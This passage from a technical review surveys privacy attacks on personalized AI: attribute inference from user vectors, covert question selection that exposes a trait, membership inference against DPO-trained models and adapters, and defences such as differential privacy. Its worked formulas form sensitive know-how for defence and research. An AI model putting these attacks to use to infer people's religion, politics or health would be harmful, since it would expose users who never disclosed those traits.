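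Personalization means inferring what people like, so some inference is unavoidable. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that the privacy problem arises when a system learns sensitive information beyond what the task needs or the user would expect, especially if it keeps that information, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the user.

### Training on the people who did disclose

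To infer a sensitive trait, an attacker needs the vectors or ratings of the target users and the same kind of data for some other users whose trait they already know. The attacker may be the data holder or an outsider who bought or stole the data. They can learn the other users' traits from surveys, sign-up forms or public profiles, so keeping a trait private gives a user little protection if enough similar users have disclosed theirs.

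The simplest attack is a logistic regression on the user vector λ:

P(trait) = σ(w · λ + b)

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the labelled users' known traits as probable as possible. Suppose it gives w = (1, −1) and b = −1. For the user from the earlier example, with λ = (1.2, −0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, and the probability of the trait is 0.73. For the second user, with λ = (0.3, 0.9), the score is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. The attacker doesn't need to know that the two numbers in λ stand for detail and informality.

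For the same reason it is no defence that single entries of a user vector have no fixed meaning. When an invertible matrix R changes the coordinates in the way Shenfeld and colleagues describe, the user vector becomes R⁻ᵀλ, and a classifier with weights Rw gives the same answer as before:

(Rw) · (R⁻ᵀλ) = wᵀRᵀR⁻ᵀλ = w · λ

The earlier change of coordinates turned (1.2, −0.8) into (1.2, 1.6). The matching weights are (3, −1), and the score is 3.6 − 1.6 − 1 = 1, as it was. The attacker doesn't need to know R either, since training on the labelled users' new vectors will find the new weights. (A penalty on large weights can shift the result a little, unless R is a pure rotation.)

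A classifier trained on one company's user vectors won't work unaltered on another's if the two systems use different coordinates. But if the systems differ only in their coordinates, an attacker who can identify a few people in both can solve for the matrix that converts one system's vectors into the other's. For vectors of eight numbers, eight people are enough in principle.

### Facebook likes

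Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the best-known demonstration in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, using the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, on average 170 per person. They put these in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then reduced each row to 100 numbers by singular value decomposition, which PReF also uses to start its search for user vectors. Regressions on those numbers predicted the traits of people left out of the training.

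The accuracy measure for traits with two possible values is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men and 0.75 among women, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians and Muslims. Whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21 was barely detectable, with an AUC of 0.60.

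A person who publicly likes "Barack Obama" has more or less announced a party, which will have made political affiliation easier to predict. But fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so to predict sexual orientation the classifier had to rely on popular but only weakly informative pages, such as "Britney Spears". Avoiding explicitly gay pages would therefore not have protected those users.

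Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion. Later work has found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlations for the five main personality traits lie between 0.29 and 0.40. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. A correlation of that size accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people, so these predictions are useful for sorting large groups but describe individuals poorly.

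### Why a high AUC does not give reliable labels

An AUC of 0.85 means that, given one random person with the trait and one without it, the classifier scores the person with the trait higher 85% of the time. It doesn't mean that the classifier is right about 85% of people. In practice, an attacker has one person at a time and doesn't know how common the trait is among similar people, so they can't work out from the AUC alone how likely a guess is to be right.

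Take a test with 85% sensitivity (it flags 85% of the people who have the trait) and 85% specificity (it clears 85% of those who don't), and apply it to 10,000 people:

| | Half have the trait | 5% have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 4,250 of 5,000 | 425 of 500 |
| Flagged wrongly | 750 of 5,000 | 1,425 of 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 85% | 23% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many people without the trait that wrongly flagging 15% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Labelling nobody as having the trait would be right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the test.

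Sexual orientation in the Facebook study is a real example of this, because only 4.3% of the men counted as gay. The AUC alone doesn't determine the test's sensitivity and specificity, which also depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each, and only about 15% of the men flagged would be gay. With a threshold strict enough to flag just 1% of the heterosexual men, slightly more than half of the men flagged would be gay, but the test would miss three quarters of the gay men.

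The attack can still do harm. In the 5% column, a flagged person is between four and five times as likely to have the trait as a person picked at random, which may be good enough for someone drawing up a list for advertising or closer scrutiny. The errors can harm the people wrongly listed. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a retailer that predicted pregnancies from purchases and sent out vouchers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to her family, or suggest one that doesn't exist, and in some places either could put her in danger. For a rare trait, most of the people exposed to such treatment would not have it.

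### Choosing questions that expose a trait

A system that chooses what to ask users has an advantage over one that relies on Facebook likes, which users chose themselves. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that uses this advantage. In it, a film or television recommender asks new users to rate a few titles, as many real ones do, but secretly picks titles whose ratings will reveal a private trait.

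Their method builds on matrix factorization, the standard recommender technique of the time and a close relative of reward factorization. It models the rating that user i gives to item j as

rᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ + zⱼₜ + noise

where uᵢ and vⱼ are vectors for the user and the item. The extra term zⱼₜ is an offset for people of type t, for example Republicans. It captures how much more or less they like the item than their individual tastes would predict. The system learns the item vectors and the offsets from users who have disclosed their type. When a new user arrives, it works out which type would make that user's ratings more probable, and discounts whatever a general taste could explain, such as a dislike of all crime dramas.

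There are two ways to pick the questions. One sorts the items in advance by the gap between the two types' offsets, largest first, so a show with offsets of +0.8 for Republicans and −0.8 for Democrats comes before one with +0.1 and −0.1. The other adapts to the user. Before each question, it calculates the chance of a wrong label after asking about each remaining item, averaged over the ratings the user might give, and picks the item with the lowest average.

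Bhagat and colleagues ran the attack on three sets of real ratings. These are the AUCs when the classifiers could use everything a user had rated:

| Dataset | Users | Trait | Factorization classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 6,000 | Gender | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| MovieLens (films) | 6,000 | Age, 18–35 or 36–65 | 0.825 | 0.906 |
| Politics-and-TV | 992 | Gender | 0.683 | 0.756 |
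| Politics-and-TV | 992 | Party | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Flixster (films) | 26,000 | Gender | 0.650 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression performed best when there was plenty of data, but the factorization classifier did better with few ratings. With 20 well-chosen films, it came reasonably close to what the other methods achieved with complete rating histories. For predicting political party, the fixed list worked about as well as the adaptive method because a few of the 50 television shows separated Republicans from Democrats so well.

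After the adaptive questions, the system predicted a user's other ratings about as accurately as after questions in random order, so poor recommendations would not have revealed the attack. Because the researchers replayed old data, they could "ask" only about titles a user had already rated. No one answered the chosen questions live, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real user would have become suspicious.

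PReF's question selection aims to reduce uncertainty about the whole user vector, and it needs no labels. Turning it toward a single trait would take a small change. If a classifier with weights w predicts the trait, the uncertainty that matters is wᵀH⁻¹w, where H is PReF's matrix of what it has learned so far. A question with feature difference d and predicted probability p reduces this uncertainty by

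q(wᵀH⁻¹d)² / (1 + q dᵀH⁻¹d), where q = p(1 − p)

In the earlier example, PReF had already used four questions about detail, so its next one was about informality. If party correlates only with the taste for detail, so that w = (1, 0), the attacker learns nothing about party from the informality question, but a fifth question about detail would lower the uncertainty from 0.91 to 0.74.

A personalized chatbot would also have more freedom than the 2013 recommender, which had to find revealing titles in a catalogue. PReF generates its pairs of answers, so it could make them differ in whatever direction separates the two groups. This follows from the mathematics, but no experiment has yet tried it on users.

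### What embeddings in newer recommenders reveal

Modern recommenders learn their user embeddings with neural networks, and users' traits can still be inferred from these embeddings. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three types of recommender on data from film, music and short-video services, without any information about gender or age. They gave an attacker the embeddings of all users and the traits of 80% of them, and tested the attack on the remaining 20%.

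They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies within each group, so always guessing the larger group scores no better than chance. For gender, it was between 62% and 75%, where chance is 50%. For age in three groups, it was between 54% and 62% on two of the datasets, where chance is 33%. On a third dataset, a collection of music listening called LFM-2B, the attack on age did no better than chance, although gender was detectable in the same embeddings.

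A linear classifier scored 74.9% at predicting gender on MovieLens, compared with 75.4% for the best neural network. The argument about changing coordinates therefore applies to almost all of the leak in that dataset, and the attack takes no special skill. However, the only traits named in these tests are gender and age. For politics, the recommender evidence is still the 2013 work on likes and television.

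Companies also share embeddings of items, partly because people can't read them. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested how much protection this gives. An attacker compared embeddings of film plots with embeddings of other descriptions of the same films, written independently by a language model. The attacker's score was the average of 1 divided by the right film's rank, so a score of 1 would mean ranking the right film first every time. With 1,000 films, the score was between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the embedding model. Rewriting the plots to leave out names and other identifiers lowered it to between 0.43 and 0.51, but also made the recommender's rating predictions worse.

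That attack identifies films rather than people's traits, but it is also relevant to preference data. Storing answers as embeddings does not make a log of which ones a user chose any more anonymous, at least against someone who can guess what the answers might have been. Anyone who recovers the answers can study the user's choices directly.

### Removing a trait from the record

Most defences try to train a recommender whose embeddings work for recommending but can't be used to infer the trait. Adversarial training does this by training the recommender against a simulated attacker. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 943 MovieLens users. The attacker's inputs were each user's rated films and the new recommendations. Its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.60 for gender, from 0.71 to 0.54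 for age and from 0.83 to 0.73 for occupation. The share of recommended films that the user had actually rated fell only from 15.6% to 15.2%.

Occupation evidently remained quite predictable. When the researchers trained the system to hide gender alone, the AUC for age was 0.68 instead of 0.54. This type of defence protects the traits it is trained to hide, but a user may care about others.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, object that adversarial training teaches the recommender to resist one simulated attacker, while a real one can use any classifier. Results from Feng and colleagues support this objection. In one test, on a large set of Last.fm listeners, adversarial training raised the attack's success at inferring gender from 72% to 98%.

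Their own method, RAID, works without simulating an attacker. It first trains the recommender normally for a while, then computes a central distribution between, say, men's and women's embeddings and pulls both groups toward it until they overlap. If the two groups have the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart. RAID moves the larger group less. It also keeps the central distribution from becoming too compact, because embeddings that all look alike would be useless for recommending.

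| Defence | Average fall in the attack's balanced accuracy | Average loss in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to finished embeddings | 19% | 59% |
| Adjusting finished embeddings to hide the trait | 22% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

The noise in the first row is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a result but was not designed to hide traits. On MovieLens, RAID lowered the gender attack's score from about 75% to 50%, which is chance. It worked less well on the Last.fm listeners, where the attack still scored 64% against one of the three recommenders, down from 73%.

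To hide religion with either adversarial training or RAID, the developer needs to know the religion of many users, and so has to collect the data that the defence is meant to protect. Both methods also assume an honest holder. Beigi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that they treat the recommender as trusted. In the attack by Bhagat and colleagues, the recommender is the attacker and would have no reason to use either defence.

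Removing a sensitive attribute from user vectors could reduce accuracy much more in a preference model that is supposed to reflect a user's opinions than in a film recommender. Suppose 80% of conservatives and 30% of liberals prefer one answer to another, and the two groups are equally large. If their user vectors have the same distribution, the model's average prediction must be the same for both groups. The best it can do is 55%, which is off by 25 points for each. Film recommenders lose little accuracy when gender is removed because most of what people like in films has little to do with gender. A developer can hide users' politics without losing much accuracy only if their choices hardly depend on politics.

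### The missing test on personalized reward models

Nobody appears to have published a test of attribute inference on the user vectors of a personalized reward model for a language model. The case that it would work relies on an analogy with recommenders. The two are mathematically similar, since both compress a person's choices into a short list of numbers that multiplies a shared set of features. *EpiPersona* (2026), which presents its own preference model, warns that learned representations of users may encode political beliefs, health conditions or socioeconomic status, but does not measure this.

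The closest experiment is in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), which describes embeddings learned from the labels people gave to texts, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the researchers grouped these embeddings, the groups differed in their typical demographic features. Judging the tone of a sentence is much like choosing between two answers. But a difference between groups doesn't show how often a classifier would correctly infer one annotator's demographics, and the model was not a reward model. The value profiles that separated conservatives from liberals came from answers to an opinion survey, so they don't show how well sensitive attributes can be inferred from ratings either.

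Research on people's writing suggests that an attacker may sometimes be able to infer sensitive attributes without labels. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) uses each author's posts to learn a vector for that author in the same space as a language model's words, then measures whether the vector lies closer to one list of phrases or to an opposing one, such as gun safety and gun rights. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models could reliably identify the politics of Reddit and Debate.org users, even from discussions that were not openly political. Text profiles and saved memories are also written in words, so this result applies to them more directly than findings about films do. Someone who holds user vectors could do something roughly equivalent by writing one answer in favour of gun rights and one in favour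 of gun safety, then computing which one the reward model scores higher for that user. The scores could still reflect the style of the two answers.

The recommender results might not fully carry over to chatbots. Thousands of people rate the same film, while chatbot users mostly see answers that nobody else has seen, so their choices are harder to compare. The Facebook study used 100 numbers per person, while PReF used eight for each volunteer. Much of what those eight numbers capture is a taste for length or formality, which may have little to do with religion or political party. However, unlike a list of films, a chatbot can ask a user moral or political questions directly.

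The data for a direct test already exists. According to *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), PRISM links its conversations to nine traits of the participants, including religion, race and age, but not party. A researcher could train a classifier on most participants' vectors and test whether it predicts the others' religion better than the base rate. If it did, about six conversations per person would be enough to infer something about religion. But vectors built from so few conversations would be noisy, so a negative result would be weak evidence about a chatbot that has recorded one person's choices for years.

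## Finding out whether a person's choices were used in training

A shared model, such as the function φ in PReF, keeps traces of the choices that developers trained it on. *Membership inference* means determining whether a particular record or person was in a model's training data. To test one comparison, an attacker needs the question, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and some access to the model. An attacker testing for a person looks for signs that any of that person's choices were used in training, and may not have any of the actual records.

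Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot on comparisons that its patients made. An attacker who finds out that one patient, Anna, made some of those comparisons has carried out *membership inference*. In *attribute inference*, the attacker uses choices they already have to predict something about Anna, such as her religion. In *re-identification*, the attacker has the records without names and works out which ones are Anna's. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who learned two years ago that they had early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the whole description.

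*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests a related attack, in which the attacker knows the question and both answers and guesses which answer the person preferred. If the question is about abortion, a correct guess can reveal the person's view on abortion as well as the fact that the record was in the training data.

### When membership is sensitive

If a chatbot company trains on nearly all its users' choices, an attacker learns little from finding out that it included a particular user's. Inclusion is sensitive when the people in the dataset share something they might want to keep private. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) mentions a model trained only on data from people with a rare disease, where finding out that someone's data was used reveals their diagnosis. If a political party trains a campaign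 assistant on its members' choices, finding out that someone's choices were used reveals which party they belong to.

A membership test can also check a suspicion about one record. An employer who suspects that an employee asked a chatbot how to form a union could write a likely version of the comparison and test whether it was in the training data. A positive result would suggest that someone submitted it, but would identify the person only if the question contained enough detail.

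The same test could help a person who suspects a company of training on their choices without permission. To accuse the company, they would need a test that rarely gives false positives.

### Comparing a trained model with a reference

How much a chatbot reveals about its preference data depends on how the developer trained it. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, trains the chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

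Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack called PREMIA for this kind of data. A high probability for an answer proves little on its own, because any language model gives bland text a high probability. PREMIA therefore compares the trained model π with a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before preference training. For a prompt x and an answer y, it computes

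ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

and then, for the whole comparison,

Δρ = ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected)

If Δρ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the comparison was in the training data. Suppose training made the chosen answer three times as probable and the rejected answer half as probable. Then Δρ is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a similar pair outside the training data, the ratios might be 1.4 and 0.9, so Δρ would be 0.5. A threshold of 1 would classify both pairs correctly.

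The formula for DPO shows why it leaks. For each recorded pair, training minimizes

−log σ(β log ρ(chosen) − β log ρ(rejected))

so it widens almost exactly the gap that PREMIA measures. Under PPO, the recorded choices reach the chatbot only through the reward model, and the chatbot practises on answers it wrote itself. Feng, Kasa and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO fits its training data more closely, and that smaller datasets leak more. Their proofs need simplifying assumptions, such as perfect optimization without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

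They tested the attack on two public datasets. In the Stack Exchange set, which comes from a question-and-answer site for programmers, the answer with more votes counts as chosen. In the IMDB set of film reviews, the more positive text does. These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights:

| What the attacker tests | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
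|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer alone | 0.803 | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.507 |
| Rejected answer alone | 0.760 | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.527 |
| Whole comparison | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack was close to reliable against the DPO model but close to chance against the PPO model. PPO also scored slightly higher on the reward model, so the safer method didn't reduce quality in this test. The IMDB task was so easy that Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected answers over 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data, so memorizing individual pairs would have helped it little. The much smaller GPT-2 leaked more on the same task, with an AUC of 0.771 for whole comparisons under DPO.

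Votes and sentiment decided which answer counted as chosen in these datasets, so neither consists of one person's private choices. The attacker also needs the probabilities that the model gives to particular answers. These are easy to get from a model that anyone can download, but commercial chatbots usually don't provide them. The exact reference model matters less, since the AUC on Stack Exchange was still 0.86 to 0.88 when the reference was a related model of a different size.

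PPO protects the choices from people who can query only the chatbot. But the reward model still learned directly from those choices, and many personalized systems keep using a reward model after training. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out how this could leak information about the training data. When a system generates several answers and shows the one with the highest reward, a small change in the reward model can change how often each answer is shown. An attacker who sees enough selections might detect the influence of particular training records without seeing any scores.

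### From one comparison to one person

PREMIA requires the comparison itself, which an outsider will seldom have. Kandpal and colleagues studied an attacker who has only other texts by the same person, and called the attack user inference. If a company trained a model on employees' emails, for example, the attacker might have a few emails from one employee that the company never used. For m such texts, the attacker computes

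T = (1/m) Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

where p is the trained model's probability for a text and p_ref the reference model's. A high T means that training made this person's way of writing more probable.

The researchers trained two small language models on Reddit comments from 5,194 users, emails from 136 senders at the energy company Enron, and news articles from 2,839 websites, treating each website as a user. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker and kept some users out of training. Using the attack, they could often tell users whose texts were used in training from those who were left out, at times almost perfectly. The attack worked especially well on the Enron emails.

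In a simplified model, Kandpal and colleagues show that the average of T is at most α · χ², where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their texts differ from everyone else's. A person who supplies 0.1% of the data and has a χ² of 5 can raise the average by no more than 0.005. If they supply 10%, the limit is 0.5. In their experiments, people who contributed a lot, or wrote unusually, were also easier to detect. Even an email signature can make someone easier to detect. When the researchers created artificial users whose texts shared such a feature, the attack's AUC rose by up to 40%.

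People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalization, and this result suggests that their data would also be the easiest to detect. However, the experiment used text people wrote themselves. In a preference record, the person typically writes only the question, and a model writes both answers. That leaves less personal style to detect, unless the questions or the pattern of choices are distinctive.

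### Adapters and badly designed tests

An adapter can reveal information about its training data even though it changes few of a model's weights. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on LoRA, the most widely used type of adapter. They trained adapters for three language models on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, using 8,000 to 10,000 items from each, and tried fifteen attacks. After three passes through the data, the best attacks on Llama-2 reached AUCs of 0.765 for the news articles, 0.721 for the conversations and 0.775 for the exam questions. The researchers consider three passes a conservative setting because the models had not yet badly overfitted. After ten passes, the best AUC approached 1.

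Using the original model, which anyone can download, as a reference made the attacks stronger. On the medical questions, it raised the best AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. This experiment didn't use preference data, and its attacker had full access to both models. The test would also be different for an adapter trained for one user, because that user would already be known to be in the training data and the only question would be whether a particular conversation was.

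Many other membership tests on language models are unreliable. Researchers often don't know which texts a company used in pretraining, so they have treated texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. A classifier can then succeed by recognizing newer topics and vocabulary. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets from this literature and found that a classifier could detect these differences from word counts alone, without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion and recommended discarding the datasets.

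Fairer tests on pretraining data have mostly given results near chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests this is because a model that sees each text about once in a huge collection may retain little of it, and because many texts outside the collection closely resemble texts in it. Preference training uses much less data, often in several passes, so these results are weak evidence of how well such tests would work there.

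Ran and colleagues avoided the design flaw by drawing members and non-members at random from the same dataset. The PREMIA experiment used the training and evaluation parts of each dataset, which could differ. But a difference in the texts would probably have helped the attack on the PPO models too, and that attack performed near chance.

*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC, the usual measures of an attack's success, can reflect quirks of a dataset or a model's architecture rather than memorization. AUC also averages over all thresholds, including those at which an attack wrongly flags a large share of non-members. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, therefore report the share of members an attack detects when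 it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Their method detected 14.0%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 patients in a region contributed to a model. At this setting, the new method would correctly flag about 140 people and wrongly flag 99, so 59% of its flags would be right. The earlier method would correctly flag 18 and also wrongly flag 99, so 15% of its flags would be right. The new method would miss most participants, but a person it flagged would have good reason to worry that their participation had been exposed.

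### Differential privacy and randomized response

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change what a computation releases. A randomized computation M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. Apart from that allowance, including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8.

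These factors also limit membership inference. If records are chosen as members at random, and again ignoring δ, the definition implies that no attack can have an expected AUC above σ(ε). This limit is 0.525 for ε = 0.1 and 0.73 for ε = 1. For ε = 8 it is 0.9997, so the guarantee would permit an almost perfect attack, though real attacks may do much worse.

Randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, is one of the simplest ways to meet the definition. When a user picks one of two answers, their device reports the true choice with probability σ(ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. With ε = 1, about 73% of reports are true and 27% are false, a ratio of about 2.7, which the definition allows. Nobody can be sure of a particular choice, but a developer who knows the error rate can still estimate the overall split. If 60% of people prefer direct answers, about 54.6% of the reports will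 favour them, and the developer can work back from that to 60%.

The protection weakens when one person makes many choices. Suppose someone picks the same side of the immigration debate 20 times, and the device randomizes each choice with ε = 1. The limits add up, so ε for all 20 choices together can reach 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. In practice, there is about a 98% chance that most of the 20 reports show the person's real side.

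User-level differential privacy addresses this by applying the same inequality to datasets that differ in everything one person contributed. To keep the total ε at 1 across 20 choices, randomized response can use an ε of only 0.05 for each. Each report is then true 51% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss.

### Protecting everything one person contributed

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents AUP-RLHF, a method that avoids most of this loss by adding noise during training instead of altering the choices. At each step, the method calculates how the reward model should change to fit each person's choices better, and averages this change over all of that person's choices. It tends to leave out people whose averages lie far from the others, and adds random noise to the mean of the rest. When each person makes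 many choices, the averages differ less between people, so less noise is needed to hide any one person's average. In the mathematical analysis, more choices per person increase the error of randomized response but reduce the error bound for AUP-RLHF.

The researchers tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 judged the privately trained model's summaries against summaries from the same model before preference training. The privately trained model won 63% of the time with ε = 8, but only 39% of the time with the stronger protection of ε = 3, so at that level developers would have done better to skip preference training. AUP-RLHF beat the other user-level methods in these tests, so the poor result is due to the strong protection and not to a weakness of one method.

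AUP-RLHF protects a person's choices but treats the questions and answers as public. That may be reasonable for paid annotators who judge texts from a public collection, but it doesn't protect a chatbot user whose question describes an illness. Leaving out unusual people could also make the shared model worse for minorities, although the experiments didn't measure this.

Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the question, both answers and the choice. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small linear reward model on its internal features. During training, they limit how far any one record can move the weights and then add noise. The chatbot, which is never trained on the private data, writes several answers, and the reward model picks one. This selection does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because anything a system computes from a differentially private result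 without going back to the data keeps the same guarantee.

With 32,000 training comparisons from a public dataset, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 58.9% of new pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that train the chatbot privately scored 52–53%, where chance is 50%. The comparison is not exact because Cho and Sun had to score those methods by the probabilities the chatbot gave to answers. A larger ε means less noise but improved accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the simple reward model limited accuracy more than the noise did.

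This guarantee covers one record at a time. For someone who contributed 20 comparisons at ε = 0.5, the combined limit could be as high as ε = 10. AUP-RLHF covers all of a person's choices but none of the text. Cho and Sun's method does cover the text, though not the person's whole contribution.

### How small ε has to be

A guarantee of ε = 8 is formally weak, but many developers hope it is enough to stop real attacks. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, using four ways of adapting a language model and six text datasets. In the stronger of the two attacks below, the reference model is a copy that the attacker trains on similar data. In the weaker attack, it is the original model.

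| Attack and data | AUC without differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack, text similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger attack, text unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker attack, text similar to the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker attack, text unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε should be below 0.1. Their results show that ε = 8 does not stop a well-equipped attacker, but they give weaker support for 0.1 as the exact threshold. At ε = 0.1, the definition limits the expected AUC to about 0.525, yet the stronger attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64. Part of those scores must therefore come from something other than the influence of individual records, such as a difference between members and non-members or the selection of the best attack settings.

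Attack success also depended on the type of adaptation. At ε = 8, on text similar to the pretraining data, the stronger attack scored 0.71 against LoRA adapters and 0.90 against prefix tuning, which trains artificial inputs placed before the text, much as P-DPO does with its user embeddings. On text unlike the pretraining data, the attack scored about the same against both.

Ran and colleagues found differential privacy more effective. Even at ε = 10, it lowered the AUC of their best attacks on Llama-2 to between 0.52 and 0.54. Those attacks mostly used the original model as their reference, like the weaker attack in the table, so the two studies are compatible. However, the adapted models predicted new text less well, and training took 7 to 31 times as long. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with very small drawbacks,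 but it provides no privacy guarantee.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used an attack like PREMIA against models trained on preference data by DPO. Adding differential privacy to the training did not protect sufficiently against the attack. Generating artificial comparisons under differential privacy, and training only on those, reduced the attack's success to near chance. This may be because the chatbot never trains on a real comparison.

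### Why a user vector stays readable

All these defences protect a person's data inside a model that many people share. Such a model should hardly change when one person's data is added or removed, so it can be both private and useful if enough people contribute data. But a user vector is useful only if it changes with its user's choices.

This conflict follows directly from the definition. Suppose a system computes vectors that point to the user's side of a political question 90% of the time. A user on the opposite side would get a vector pointing to the first user's side 10% of the time. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 9, so ε for that user's choices must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. For a vector that is right 99% of the time, ε must be at least about 4.6. Anyone who holds the vector and reads the user's politics from it will be right as often as the system that personalizes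 with it.

A developer can train φ with differential privacy and still fit each λ to the user's exact choices. An outsider who queries φ would learn little about whether a given user took part in training, but the holder of λ could still examine that user's preferences. Randomized response on the user's device would hide individual choices from the holder, but the system would then have to personalize from the randomized reports.

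Differential privacy also doesn't prevent attribute inference, because it allows a model to learn what is true of people in general. A company could train a classifier with differential privacy on the vectors of people who disclosed their religion, then use it to infer the religion of people who didn't.

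## Learning about a user from how a personalized system behaves

Suppose Tom has an assistant that arranges lunches with his business contacts. A supplier asks it to suggest a restaurant near the station for Thursday, and it picks a vegetarian one. A month later she asks it to order food for a meeting, and it chooses a vegetarian caterer. Nobody mentioned diet either time. The supplier can't log in to Tom's account or read what the assistant stores about him, but she can reasonably guess that it has recorded a preference for vegetarian food.

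*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* uses the term "behavioural leakage" for what other people can learn about a user from a personalized system's outputs or actions. Encryption and access controls don't stop it, because they protect the user's record but not the system's choices based on it. Deleting a user's old conversations doesn't stop it either if a summary or user vector made from them still guides the assistant.

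### What the supplier can conclude

An assistant's choice is stronger evidence of a user's preference when the assistant rarely makes that choice for users without the preference. Suppose 5% of users have a vegetarian preference on record, and the assistant suggests vegetarian food 90% of the time for them and 20% of the time for everyone else. One vegetarian suggestion then raises the probability that Tom's record contains the preference from 5% to 19%. Three suggestions raise it to 83%, and four raise it to 96%.

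This calculation treats the choices as independent, but they may not be. If the best restaurant near the station happens to be vegetarian, the supplier will get the same suggestion every time she asks. The catering order is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which restaurants are near the station.

The choices are evidence that the assistant has a dietary preference on record for Tom. The record could be wrong about him, for example if it dates from a dinner he planned for a vegetarian guest. The choices also don't show why he would avoid meat. He might be Hindu, object to killing animals or be following a doctor's advice. If the record contains only "prefers vegetarian food", the supplier can't tell these reasons apart, however many lunch choices she sees. She could only guess from how common each reason is among vegetarians. To support a claim about religion, she would need a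 task in which a record of Tom's religion would change the outcome, such as picking a meeting date close to a religious festival.

### Testing explanations with ordinary requests

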